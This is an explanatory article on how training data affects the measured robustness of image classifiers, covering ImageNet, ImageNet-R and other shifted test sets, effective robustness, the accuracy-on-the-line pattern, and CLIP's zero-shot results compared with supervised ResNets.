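# How training data affects the measured robustness of image classifiers

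## Image classifiers, shifted test sets and ImageNet-R

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and picks one name for it from a fixed list. The standard test is ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs of 1,000 kinds of object. Two classifiers with the same ImageNet score can differ by tens of percentage points on ImageNet-R, a test set of drawings, toys, sculptures and other depictions of the same kinds of object. ResNet-101, a 101-layer network trained on ImageNet's own photographs, gets 76.2% of ImageNet right and 37.7% of ImageNet-R, according to *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024). CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on captioned pictures from the web, can match ResNet-101 on ImageNet and do far better on ImageNet-R. CLIP may have learned something more general about what objects look like, or its training data may just have included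 many drawings and toys. Since 2021 researchers have been trying to measure how much of the difference each explanation accounts for.

### Learning from labelled photographs

Most papers use the 2012 version of ImageNet. It has 1,281,167 training photographs, between 732 and 1,300 per class, and 50,000 validation photographs, 50 per class. It also has 100,000 test photographs, but the organisers keep the labels hidden, so papers usually report accuracy on the validation set.

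*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the dataset's builders collected and labelled the images. They queried several image search engines with the synonyms for each class, sometimes adding a broader word ("whippet dog" as well as "whippet"), and translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian to widen the pool. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, then voted on whether each image showed the object. Harder classes needed more votes, so confirming that a picture showed a Burmese cat might take five people, while confirming that it showed a cat would take fewer. When the team checked 1,500 of the test images by hand, they found only 5 wrong labels. Some of the classes are very fine-grained, and 120 of the 1,000 are breeds of dog.

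During training, a neural network takes in a photograph and returns 1,000 numbers, one for each class. The softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities that add up to one. The loss, which training tries to reduce, is the negative logarithm of the probability on the correct class. If that probability is 0.9, the loss is about 0.1, and if it is 0.01, the loss is about 4.6. After each batch of photographs, an algorithm slightly adjusts the network's weights in the direction that lowers the loss. Training repeats this over many passes through the training set. At test time, the network's answer is the class with the highest number, and accuracy (strictly, "top-1 accuracy") is the share of test images it classifies correctly.

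This training produces a *supervised ImageNet model*, which can only output one of 1,000 class names. The procedure does not favour recognising a fox by its outline if the texture of its fur is enough to identify it.

### Learning from captions

OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million images, each paired with the text that accompanied it on the web, without a list of classes. According to *CLIP*, OpenAI's announcement of the model, the training task is to predict which of 32,768 randomly sampled text snippets came with a given image.

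The model has two networks: an image encoder, which turns a picture into a vector (a list of a few hundred numbers), and a text encoder, which turns a piece of text into a vector of the same length. The cosine of the angle between the two vectors, called their cosine similarity, measures how well the picture and the text match. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

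Training takes a batch of $N$ image-text pairs and computes the similarity of every image with every text, $N^2$ values in all. Only $N$ of these belong to true pairs. The loss treats each image as a small classification problem in which the $N$ texts are the options and its own caption is the correct one. Then it does the same the other way round, with each text choosing among the $N$ images, and averages everything:

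$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s_{ij}/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right]$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity between image $i$ and text $j$. The temperature $\tau$ controls how heavily the loss penalises a wrong caption that scores almost as high as the right one, and training adjusts it along with the weights. Each fraction is the same softmax as before, with the contents of the batch in place of the classes. The loss falls when true pairs become more similar relative to false ones, which is why the model is called a *contrastive image-text model*.

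To use such a model as a classifier, a researcher writes each class name into a short prompt, such as "a photo of a dog". The text encoder turns each prompt into a vector once, and the image encoder turns each test picture into a vector. The model predicts the class whose prompt vector has the highest cosine similarity with the picture's vector. The prompt vectors replace the final layer of a supervised classifier, so a researcher can change the list of classes by editing the prompts. OpenAI reports that results can shift with the wording of the prompts, and that finding a good one sometimes takes trial and error.

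This procedure is *zero-shot classification*, which means that the model was not trained on the test's own training set. CLIP can classify ImageNet photographs without having used any of ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled training examples. The 400 million web images it was trained on may still have included dogs, or even cartoons of dogs.

### "Out-of-distribution" is a relation

A *distribution shift* is a difference between the kind of images a model was trained on and the kind it is tested on. Test images of the same kind as the training images are *in-distribution* (ID), and images of a different kind are *out-of-distribution* (OOD). Whether a test set is OOD depends on the model's training data, although people often write "an OOD test set" as though this were a property of the test set alone. For example, a set of cartoons is OOD for a network trained only on photographs but ID for one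 trained on comic books.

For most of the 2010s, calling a test set out-of-distribution (OOD) without naming the training set did little harm, because the training set was nearly always ImageNet. It does cause problems for models trained on web data. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) point out in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* that the usual OOD test sets are called OOD because they share ImageNet's classes but differ from its photographs in style, pose, scale, background or viewpoint. They do not necessarily differ from LAION-400M, the public set of about 400 million web image-text pairs that researchers use to train open versions of CLIP.

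The problem had already appeared in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, the paper that introduced ImageNet-R. Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) tested two ways of giving a network more data before its final training on ImageNet. The first used ImageNet-21K, a larger version of ImageNet with about 14 million labelled images, and barely reduced the error of a ResNet-50 (a 50-layer version of ResNet-101) on ImageNet-R, from 63.9% to 62.8%. The second used about a billion Instagram pictures with their hashtags as labels, and the error of a larger network, a ResNeXt-101, fell from 57.5% to 24.2%. But ImageNet's collectors had excluded drawings, which are common on Instagram. The team wrote that without looking at the Instagram images, they could not tell whether ImageNet-R was a shift at all for that network.

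The two runs use different networks and different amounts of data (the Instagram set is roughly seventy times larger), so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of having drawings in the training set. The comparison still shows why a large gain on ImageNet-R is hard to interpret when nobody has examined the training data.

### The five usual test sets

Researchers distinguish *synthetic* shifts, made by altering existing images with a computer, from *natural* shifts, which come from differences among real images. The best-known synthetic test, ImageNet-C, applies 15 corruptions such as noise, blur and simulated fog to ImageNet's validation photographs, each at 5 strengths. The dispute over CLIP is mostly about natural shifts. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) lists the five natural shifts that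 recur throughout the literature. *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization* (2023) uses the same five and describes ObjectNet's photographs as showing objects in cluttered surroundings and unusual poses.

| Test set | What changes relative to ImageNet | How the makers gathered the images | Images | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | Very little: new photographs, with small differences in the crowdsourcing | They repeated the process behind ImageNet's validation set | 10,000 | 1,000 |
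| ImageNet-R | Style and material: art, toys, sculpture, embroidery and so on | Mostly Flickr searches, followed by two rounds of human checking | 30,000 | 200 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Style: black-and-white sketches | Web image searches for sketches of each class | about 50,000 | 1,000 |
| ObjectNet | Background, rotation and viewpoint | Crowd workers photographed real objects in randomly assigned arrangements | about 50,000 | 313, of which 113 match ImageNet classes |
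| ImageNet-A | Difficulty for one particular network | They kept natural photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified | about 7,500 | 200 |

These test sets are quite different from one another. ImageNet-V2 is so close to the original ImageNet that Mayilvahanan and colleagues count it as in-distribution, whereas Fang and colleagues list it among the shifts. ObjectNet changes the scene but still uses photographs of real objects. Only ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch replace photographs of objects with depictions of them, so ImageNet's "photos only" rule and the web's lack of one should matter most on these two sets.

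### How ImageNet-R came about

Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to know whether classifiers could recognise objects without their natural texture. Earlier work had found that ImageNet classifiers rely heavily on texture. People don't seem to need it, and can recognise a scene from a line drawing as quickly and accurately as from a photograph. ImageNet could not test this because its instructions to annotators specified "photos only, no painting, no drawings, etc.", so the team collected the kinds of images those instructions excluded.

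The ImageNet-R team first cut ImageNet's 1,000 classes to 200. They wanted classes that could be labeled reliably and on which any mistake by a classifier would be glaring. With all 1,000 classes, annotators would have had to tell a drawing of a Norwich terrier from a drawing of a Norfolk terrier. A few other classes, such as triceratops, already had many renditions in ImageNet. Some objects were also less popular subjects than others, so pictures of radiators were harder to find than pictures of strawberries.

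Next they searched for images, primarily on Flickr, by combining class names with words for a style or material. These words included "art", "cartoon", "graffiti", "embroidery", "origami", "plush object", "sculpture", "tattoo", "toy" and "video game". Mechanical Turk workers filtered the results using a modified version of the ImageNet-V2 interface. For the query "lighthouse cartoon", for example, workers selected the images that were renditions of a lighthouse. Graduate students then checked by hand that each remaining image had the correct label and did not show objects from more than one class.

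The last source of images for ImageNet-R was ImageNet-Sketch, a set of line drawings that Wang and colleagues introduced in 2019. The ImageNet-R team left out mirrored duplicates, entirely black images, and the "pirate ship" class, which the original collectors had gathered incorrectly. Because the two datasets share images, a good score on one is not fully independent confirmation of a good score on the other. ImageNet-Sketch has about 50 drawings per class, or about 10,000 for ImageNet-R's 200 classes, so the overlap could be as much as a third of ImageNet-R.

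The search terms also show that "rendition" is a loose category. A *rendition* is any depiction of an object, such as a painting, a toy or a sculpture, and a *natural image* is a photograph of the object itself. A cartoon of a lighthouse is plainly a rendition. A snapshot of a plush dog is a rendition of a dog too, but it is also an ordinary photograph, so a collector who was excluding "drawings" might well have kept it. Later studies define renditions differently, which affects how many they find in a training set.

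The source of the images also matters. Much of ImageNet came from Flickr, so the two sets share a website. But images on Flickr are on the public web, often with titles and tags that describe them, and contrastive models learn from this kind of material.

### Two hundred classes against a thousand

ResNet-101 scores 76.2% on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, and 37.7% on ImageNet-R, which has 200. Because the two scores cover different sets of classes, the 38.5-point difference between them does not measure how much accuracy the network loses on renditions compared with photographs.

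A shorter list of classes makes the task easier even if the images stay the same. Suppose a photograph's true class is among the 200, and a network gives it a probability of 0.40 and a lookalike class 0.45. Over 1,000 classes this counts as an error. If the lookalike is not among the 200, and the evaluation ignores every class outside that list, the same output counts as correct. Random guessing explains a small part of the difference, since it gets 0.5% right with 200 classes and 0.1% with 1,000. The choice of classes probably explains more, because ImageNet-R's classes were deliberately chosen to avoid pairs that are hard to tell apart.

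Restricting both tests to the 200 ImageNet-R classes makes their accuracies comparable. The ImageNet test then uses only the 10,000 validation photographs from those classes, and on both tests the prediction is the class with the highest output among the 200. For a zero-shot model, writing 200 prompts instead of 1,000 is enough. Researchers call the reduced photograph set ImageNet-200. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) follows this procedure and uses ImageNet-200 as the clean baseline for ImageNet-R.

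Hendrycks and colleagues measured errors of 7.9% for ResNet-50 and 6.8% for ResNet-152 on ImageNet-200, against 63.9% and 58.7% on ImageNet-R. The like-for-like drops in accuracy are therefore 56.0 and 51.9 points. ResNet-101 is between these two models in size and presumably in accuracy, so the naive figure of 38.5 points is too low by about 15 points.

Comparing two models with each other on ImageNet-R is safer, provided that both choose from the same 200 class names. But two models that tie on ImageNet's 1,000 classes may not tie on those 200. OpenAI notes that zero-shot CLIP struggles with very fine distinctions, such as those between car models or flower species. If it also loses points on ImageNet's dog breeds, then a CLIP model that ties with a ResNet on all 1,000 classes may already be ahead on photographs of the 200 easier classes. That lead would have to be small, since ResNet-50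 already gets 92.1% of ImageNet-200 right. But a small lead on photographs can accompany a larger one on renditions. For example, ResNet-152 beats ResNet-50 by 1.1 points on ImageNet-200 and by 5.2 on ImageNet-R.

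## 2019 to 2021: accuracy on shifted images follows accuracy on ImageNet

For classifiers trained on ImageNet, accuracy on ImageNet closely predicted accuracy on several shifted test sets. Researchers later used this relationship as the baseline for judging CLIP, so the claim that CLIP is unusually robust depends on how the baseline works and where it fails.

### A second ImageNet test set

By 2019 researchers had been tuning models against the same ImageNet validation photographs for most of a decade. This can make a model better at classifying those photographs without making it better at recognising objects. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested for this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by collecting a new test set, now known as ImageNet-V2. They took photographs from Flickr, uploaded in roughly the same period as the originals, and gave Mechanical Turk workers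 nearly the same instructions and task layout as those used for ImageNet. After removing wrong labels by hand, they ran existing models on 10,000 of the new images.

Accuracy fell by roughly 11 to 14 percentage points. PNASNet, the best model on the original photographs, went from 82.9% to 72.2%, ResNet-152 from 78.3% to 67.0%, and the much older AlexNet from 56.5% to 44.0%. Yet the ranking hardly moved. ResNet-152 came 21st on both sets and AlexNet 64th on both, while PNASNet slipped to third. A straight line summarises the results well (accuracies in per cent):

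$$\text{new accuracy} = 1.11 \times \text{original accuracy} - 20.2$$

For ResNet-152 the line gives 66.7%, against a measured 67.0%.

The slope is evidence against overfitting to the old test set. Each point gained on the old set came with about 1.1 points on the new one, whereas models that owed their high scores to years of tuning on the old photographs should have gained less on the new ones. Chance can't explain the drop, since the 95% margin of error with 10,000 images is at most about one point. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder, probably because of small differences in how annotators had selected them. They could not rule out that tuning had inflated every model's old score by about the same amount, which would leave the ranking and the slope unchanged.

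They also offered a toy model of how such a line could arise, with a warning not to take it for the true explanation. Give every image a difficulty $t$ and every classifier a skill $s$, and suppose the classifier gets the image right with probability $\Phi(s-t)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If the difficulties in a test set are normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, averaging over the images gives an accuracy of

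$$a = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right)$$

The inverse function $\Phi^{-1}$, called the probit, turns this accuracy into a linear function of skill. A second test set has its own mean and variance, but each classifier brings the same skill to it. Eliminating $s$ therefore gives a straight line between the two probit-scaled accuracies:

$$\Phi^{-1}(a_2) = \frac{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+1}}{\sqrt{\sigma_2^2+1}}\;\Phi^{-1}(a_1) + \frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{\sqrt{\sigma_2^2+1}}$$

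A harder second set lowers the line, and a narrower spread of difficulties makes it steeper. The derivation only works if the same images are hard for all the classifiers. Drawings would presumably be easier for a network trained on drawings than its accuracy on photographs suggests, so the network would be above the line.

### From raw drops to effective robustness

Subtracting a model's accuracy on the shifted set from its accuracy on the original is a misleading measure of robustness, because the drop tends to vary with the original accuracy. Recht and colleagues also rebuilt the test set of CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes. The best network lost 2.9 points on the new set and an older method lost 12.5, which makes the best network look about four times as robust. But the line relating new accuracy to original accuracy has a slope of 1.69, so more accurate models are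 expected to have much smaller drops, and both classifiers are within two points of that line. Most of the difference between their drops is therefore expected from the difference in their original accuracy.

Ranking models by their shifted accuracy alone is no better. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) imagine one model whose accuracy falls from 80% on the standard test set to 75% on the shifted one, and another whose accuracy falls from 90% to 76%. The second model is more accurate on the shifted set, even though its accuracy drops by 14 points and the first model's by only 5. A researcher needs to compare each model's shifted accuracy with that of an ordinary model of the same standard accuracy.

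Taori and colleagues get that comparison by fitting a line to *standard* models, meaning models that trained only on the usual ImageNet training set and without any technique aimed at robustness. They fit it on the logit scale, where $\text{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. This is very similar in shape to the probit scale, and it stretches the ends of the range, so that going from 98% to 99% counts for much more than going from 50% to 51%. The inverse function, $\text{expit}(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$, turns the result back into an accuracy. If $x$ is accuracy on the reference test set, the baseline prediction for the shifted set is

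$$\beta(x) = \text{expit}\big(w\,\text{logit}(x) + b\big)$$

where the fit supplies the slope $w$ and the offset $b$. The *effective robustness* of a model $f$ is whatever accuracy it has beyond this prediction:

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}}(f)\big)$$

Where a shifted set covers only some of ImageNet's classes, they compute the reference accuracy on the same classes.

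A model with 75% accuracy on ImageNet, for example, has odds of 3 to 1 of being right, so its logit is $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$. If $w = 1$ and $b = -0.6$, the predicted logit on the shifted set is 0.50, and applying expit gives a predicted accuracy of about 62%. If the model actually scores 69%, its effective robustness is about 7 points. For a standard model with 90% on ImageNet, the same baseline predicts 83%, and if the model scores exactly that, its effective robustness is zero. The two models have nearly the same raw drop, 6 and 7 points, but only the first does better than its ImageNet accuracy predicts.

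Making a model worse can raise its effective robustness. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) point out in *Accuracy on the Line* that mixing a model's answers with random guesses moves it above the line. Suppose a standard model scores 75% on ImageNet and 62% on shifted images, and half its answers are replaced with guesses among 1,000 classes. Its scores fall to about 37.5% and 31%. The baseline for a model with 37.5% on ImageNet is about 25% on shifted images, so the model has gained about 6 points of effective robustness. For this reason Taori and colleagues also report *relative robustness*, the change in shifted accuracy that an intervention causes, which is about −31 points here. A useful intervention should be positive on both measures.

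### Little except more varied data helped, and not by much

Taori and colleagues ran 204 ImageNet classifiers through 213 test conditions, for about a billion predictions in total. Most of the classifiers belong to one of three groups:

- 78 standard models;
- 86 models whose makers had tried to make them robust, by altering the training images, by changing the architecture, or by adversarial training (training on images that an algorithm has changed slightly in order to cause errors);
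- 30 models with substantially more training data than ImageNet provides.

The standard models lie almost exactly on a line for ImageNet-V2, with an $r^2$ of 1.00 after rounding (1 means every point is on the line). For ObjectNet, $r^2$ is 0.95. Most of the robustness techniques also left models on or near the line on these test sets. Only extra training data helped on several natural shifts, and the gains were small. A ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes had an effective robustness of 2.1 points, and networks trained on a billion Instagram pictures had 1.5. EfficientNet-L2, which used 300 million images from an internal Google collection, had 1.1, so its accuracy dropped by 7.5 points on ImageNet-V2 instead of 8.6.

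More data alone didn't guarantee even that much. A ResNet-101 trained on the same Google collection scored −0.23 points, despite being trained on about 300 times as much data as a standard model.

Robustness to artificial damage was a poor guide to robustness on the natural shifts. Across the non-standard models, effective robustness on computer-made corruptions correlated only weakly with effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 ($r = 0.24$), and robustness to adversarial attacks did not correlate with it ($r = -0.05$). Adversarial training did help on a video test that scores each model on its worst frame among near-identical neighbours, with an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. But the ResNet-50 models trained this way lost so much ordinary accuracy that they still did worse on the video test than one trained without it, with an average relative robustness of −8.5 points.

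### More of the same data moves a model along the line

All of this evidence came from ImageNet and closely related datasets. To find out how general the pattern was, Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models on five datasets: CIFAR-10, ImageNet, satellite images, wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, and computer-rendered household objects. The shifts included new cameras, later years, different lighting and rebuilt test sets. They tested neural networks and much older methods, such as nearest neighbours, which labels a picture by finding the most similar training pictures.

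On the probit scale, the fit was very tight for most pairs of test sets. $R^2$ was 0.996 for ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, between 0.99 and 1 for the rebuilt CIFAR-10 sets, and 0.984 for satellite images. The old methods fell on the same lines as the neural networks. The fit was much looser for the wildlife photographs, where $R^2$ was 0.536 for networks trained from scratch.

The finding that matters most for CLIP is that changing the amount of training data moved models along the line. Miller and colleagues trained networks on random subsets of CIFAR-10, from 1% to 80% of it, and compared their accuracy with the line they had already fitted. Networks trained on less data were less accurate on both test sets but stayed on the line ($R^2 = 0.99$). Training for longer or changing the size of the network also moved models along the line. Taori and colleagues had seen the same on ImageNet-V2 when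 they cut ImageNet's training set by factors of up to 32, and when they cut the number of classes from 1,000 to as few as 125.

Fang and colleagues call this an important property of effective robustness. It means that researchers can compare models trained on different amounts of data, and that a model well above the line is probably there because of something other than the amount of data. However, the experiments only show this for smaller samples of existing datasets. Taori and colleagues, whose subsets were all smaller than ImageNet, acknowledge that more data might start to improve robustness only once the training set is large enough for accuracy on the original distribution to level off.

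Training on data from a different source can move networks off the line. Miller and colleagues took networks pretrained on ImageNet and trained them further on each new task. On CIFAR-10 and the satellite images, these networks were more accurate but stayed on the line. On the wildlife photographs, they followed a different line. ImageNet networks applied to CIFAR-10 without further training also left the line, and their accuracies on the old and rebuilt test sets were closer together. Two public CLIP models, used zero-shot, were slightly above the ordinary line but below the ImageNet networks.

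Miller and colleagues give a small piece of theory that fits these results. Suppose there are two classes, each a round Gaussian cloud of points in a space with $d$ dimensions. The shift rescales the distance between the cloud centres by $\alpha$, rescales the spread by $\gamma$, and also pushes the centres in some random direction. For any linear classifier that doesn't depend on that direction,

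$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}) \approx \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}})$$

with an error that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{d}$. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to whatever direction the classifier uses, so the push hardly affects it. The result requires the classifier to be independent of the shift. As Miller and colleagues note, extra training data can contain information about the shift, and then a model may end up above the line. Real images are nothing like two Gaussian clouds, but this is the suspicion about CLIP in miniature: drawings in the training data would tell a model something about the shift from photographs to drawings.

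### Where the line fails

ImageNet-A is an exception because its makers kept only photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong. Taori and colleagues found that models weaker than ResNet-50 do little better than chance on it, while among stronger models, each extra point of accuracy on ImageNet comes with at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. Because of this sharp change, they had to fit the two groups separately.

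A more worrying exception is Camelyon17, a tumour-detection dataset of tissue images whose shifted test images come from a hospital absent from the training data. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy on images from familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on images from the new one. Their tests with added noise hinted at one possible cause. When they added ordinary Gaussian noise to CIFAR-10 images, accuracy on clean images predicted accuracy on noisy ones poorly ($R^2 = 0.44$). $R^2$ rose to 0.93 when they gave the noise the same covariance as the images, so that neighbouring pixels varied together as they do in real images.

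On some data, classifiers that are more accurate on familiar images are less accurate on shifted ones. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) returned to Camelyon17 in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. They took ten pretrained networks and retrained only the last layer of each, with ten random seeds and for one to ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 classifiers. For nearly every network, longer training went with slightly higher accuracy on the familiar hospitals and lower accuracy on the new one. The accuracies on the familiar hospitals fell in a narrow range, so they also trained sets of 24 classifiers with a penalty that pushed each to rely on different features. The accuracies of these classifiers varied more, and the inverse relation became obvious.

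Accuracy on shifted images can fall as accuracy on the original distribution rises if a cue helps on one and misleads on the other. Suppose one kind of animal usually stands on grass and another on sand in the training photographs, and the test set swaps the backgrounds. The more a classifier relies on the background, the better it does on images like the training photographs and the worse it does on the swapped ones. An earlier large study by Wenzel and colleagues had reported no such trade-offs, but Teney and colleagues think the usual way of choosing models hides them. When they kept only the classifiers with ten passes of training and plotted all ten networks together, the downward trends disappeared and the points formed a vertical band. They found inverse patterns to varying degrees on four of five further datasets, without needing the diversity penalty.

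Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data combined with nuisance features, which carry no information about the class, can be enough to make the correlation between accuracy on the original and shifted data negative. For linear classifiers, they prove a lower bound on the out-of-distribution error under these conditions. *ODP-Bench* (2025) tests methods for predicting how well models will perform on a shifted set. Current methods failed when the shift was between subgroups and an attribute was strongly but spuriously correlated with the class. They did much better on PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, when each class was evaluated separately. The average rank correlation of five methods was between 0.64 and 0.79 across the seven classes.

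The line relating accuracy on two distributions has to be checked for each pair before anyone measures a model's distance from it. It fits well for ImageNet-V2 and ObjectNet. ImageNet-R is probably also one of the milder cases, since a line drawing of a fox lacks the texture of fur but doesn't usually have the texture of another animal.

### The first results on ImageNet-R

Hendrycks and colleagues published the first ImageNet-R results in 2020, partly to dispute an early version of the work by Taori and colleagues. That version had concluded that techniques such as data augmentation (training on altered copies of the training images as well as the originals) do not help with natural shifts. The table converts the error rates reported by Hendrycks and colleagues to accuracies, again with ImageNet-200 as the matching set of photographs.

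| Model | ImageNet-200 (%) | ImageNet-R (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.1 | 36.1 | 56.0 |
| + ImageNet-21K (ten times the labelled data) | 93.0 | 37.2 | 55.8 |
| + speckle noise | 91.9 | 37.9 | 54.0 |
| + AugMix | 92.9 | 41.1 | 51.8 |
| + style transfer | 91.1 | 41.5 | 49.6 |
| + DeepAugment | 92.5 | 42.2 | 50.3 |
| + DeepAugment and AugMix | 92.0 | 46.8 | 45.2 |
| + adversarial training | 74.9 | 31.4 | 43.5 |
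| ResNet-101 | 92.9 | 39.3 | 53.6 |
| ResNet-152 | 93.2 | 41.3 | 51.9 |

Adversarial training has the smallest drop in the table but the worst accuracy on both test sets, which is a good reason not to rank methods by their drops.

The best augmentation, a combination of AugMix and DeepAugment, raised ResNet-50's accuracy on renditions by 10.7 points and left its accuracy on photographs almost unchanged. AugMix applies random mixtures of simple operations, such as shifting the picture or reducing its number of colours. DeepAugment, which Hendrycks and colleagues introduced in the same paper, passes each photograph through an image-to-image network after randomly altering the network's internals. The object usually stays recognisable, but its textures and colours are distorted. Style transfer, which repaints photographs in the styles of artworks, gained 5.4 points, slightly less than DeepAugment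 alone. A network can therefore improve on drawings and toys even if its training includes none, as long as that training makes natural texture a less reliable cue.

The 1.1 points that ImageNet-21K added to ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-R overstate the gain in robustness, because the model also became slightly more accurate on photographs. ResNet-101, without the extra data, has almost the same ImageNet-200 accuracy as the ResNet-50 trained with it and scores 2.1 points higher on ImageNet-R. The larger dataset therefore did not make ResNet-50 more robust to renditions than other models of similar accuracy on photographs.

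Taori and colleagues then added ImageNet-R and the new models to their own tests. They confirmed the gain, measuring an effective robustness of 10.2 points for ResNet-50 with both augmentations and 11.2 for a larger ResNeXt-101. On ImageNet-V2 and ObjectNet, however, DeepAugment gave no effective robustness. Hendrycks and colleagues had also found that augmentation hardly helped when they tested storefront classifiers on photographs from another country. Augmentation can therefore help with a natural shift, but the benefit seems largely confined to shifts in texture and similar image statistics.

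Models with extra training data had the highest effective robustness on ImageNet-R, up to 29.1 points. The top cluster contained EfficientNet-L2 and the networks trained on the billion Instagram pictures. Several ResNets trained on ImageNet-21K or on YFCC, a collection of 100 million Flickr items, had effective robustness near or below zero. ImageNet-R also came mostly from Flickr, so sharing a source with the test set was not enough to give these models high effective robustness.

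Taori and colleagues repeated Hendrycks and colleagues' caution about renditions in the extra data, and asked the makers of the Instagram models how common the renditions were.

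## 2021: zero-shot CLIP does far better on ImageNet-R

OpenAI's paper on CLIP, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) by Radford, Kim and colleagues, has a section on natural distribution shifts. It tests CLIP zero-shot on seven shifted sets: the five usual ones plus ImageNet-Vid and Youtube-BB, which consist of video frames. The best CLIP model uses a vision transformer, a network that cuts a picture into square patches and processes them together. It ties with ResNet-101 on ImageNet, so the two can be compared directly, without a fitted baseline. OpenAI published these accuracies for the pair:

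| Test set | ResNet-101 (%) | Zero-shot CLIP (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2 | 76.2 | 0 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 64.3 | 70.1 | 5.8 |
| ImageNet-R | 37.7 | 88.9 | 51.2 |
| ObjectNet | 32.6 | 72.3 | 39.7 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 25.2 | 60.2 | 35.0 |
| ImageNet-A | 2.7 | 77.1 | 74.4 |

CLIP classifies 88.9% of the renditions correctly. The ResNet-101 that Hendrycks and colleagues tested got 92.9% on photographs of the same 200 classes, so CLIP does almost as well on drawings and toys as an ordinary network does on photographs. The difference between CLIP and ResNet-101 is even larger on ImageNet-A, but it is less informative because that test set consists of images that ResNet-50, a similar network to ResNet-101, misclassified.

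OpenAI says that CLIP closes up to 75% of the "robustness gap", the difference between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on shifted images. This figure can't be reproduced from the table, because three of the test sets have fewer classes than ImageNet, and Radford and colleagues plot averages over all seven sets against accuracy on matching subsets of ImageNet's classes. But ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-Sketch use all 1,000 classes, so their gaps can be calculated from the table. On ImageNet-V2, the gap is 11.9 points for ResNet-101 and 6.1 for CLIP, so CLIP closes about half of it. On ImageNet-Sketch, the gap falls from 51.0 points to 16.0, a reduction of 69%.

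Some of CLIP's average gain comes from fitting its prompts to each dataset's classes, which has little to do with recognising unusual images. Youtube-BB has a "person" class and ImageNet does not, so an ImageNet classifier has to rely on "baseball player", "bridegroom" and "scuba diver", while CLIP can be given a prompt for "person". Fitting the prompts this way raised CLIP's accuracy by 26.9 points on Youtube-BB, 8.3 on ImageNet-Vid and 2.3 on ObjectNet. It made no difference on ImageNet-R, so it doesn't explain CLIP's 51.2-point gain there.

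### Training a classifier on ImageNet's photographs

OpenAI attributed supervised models' poor performance on shifted images to training for the benchmark, like a student who prepares for an exam using only past papers. Zero-shot CLIP's score should therefore be a better guide to its accuracy elsewhere. To test this, the researchers adapted CLIP to ImageNet. They froze the image encoder, ran ImageNet's training photographs through it and fitted a logistic regression to the resulting vectors. This linear classifier has one set of weights per class and replaces the prompt vectors.

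This is matched training for ImageNet, and accuracy there rose by 9.2 points, to 85.4%. Accuracy on the seven other sets fell by about a point on average. It rose by 5.8 points on ImageNet-V2 and 0.6 on Youtube-BB, but fell by 0.5 on ImageNet-Vid, 1.9 on ImageNet-A, 2.8 on ImageNet-Sketch, 3.8 on ObjectNet and 4.7 on ImageNet-R.

So about nine of the 85.4 points depend on having trained on ImageNet's own photographs. That training also raises accuracy by about six points on a test set whose makers copied ImageNet's procedure, but lowers it by about two points on average across the other six sets. These results don't show how many of ResNet-101's 76.2 points are like these nine, because ResNet-101 has no zero-shot version for comparison.

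Part of the gain could be harmless. A classifier can learn from labelled photographs how ImageNet's annotators separated similar classes, which helps little on ImageNet-R because its classes are more distinct. But accuracy also fell on ImageNet-Sketch, which has all 1,000 classes. A more likely cause of the drop is that a classifier fitted to photographs of a class relies partly on features that drawings of the class lack.

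Radford and colleagues also varied the number of labelled photographs per class from one to 128, and then used the full training set. With 16 per class, the linear classifier matched zero-shot CLIP on ImageNet but was less robust. Because the encoder and the ImageNet accuracy are the same, the difference must come from the classifier on top. The linear classifier's robustness advantage over ordinary ImageNet models shrank as the number of photographs grew, and was mostly gone with the full training set. Radford and colleagues concluded that minimising the training data specific to one distribution seems to produce high effective robustness, but lower accuracy on that distribution.

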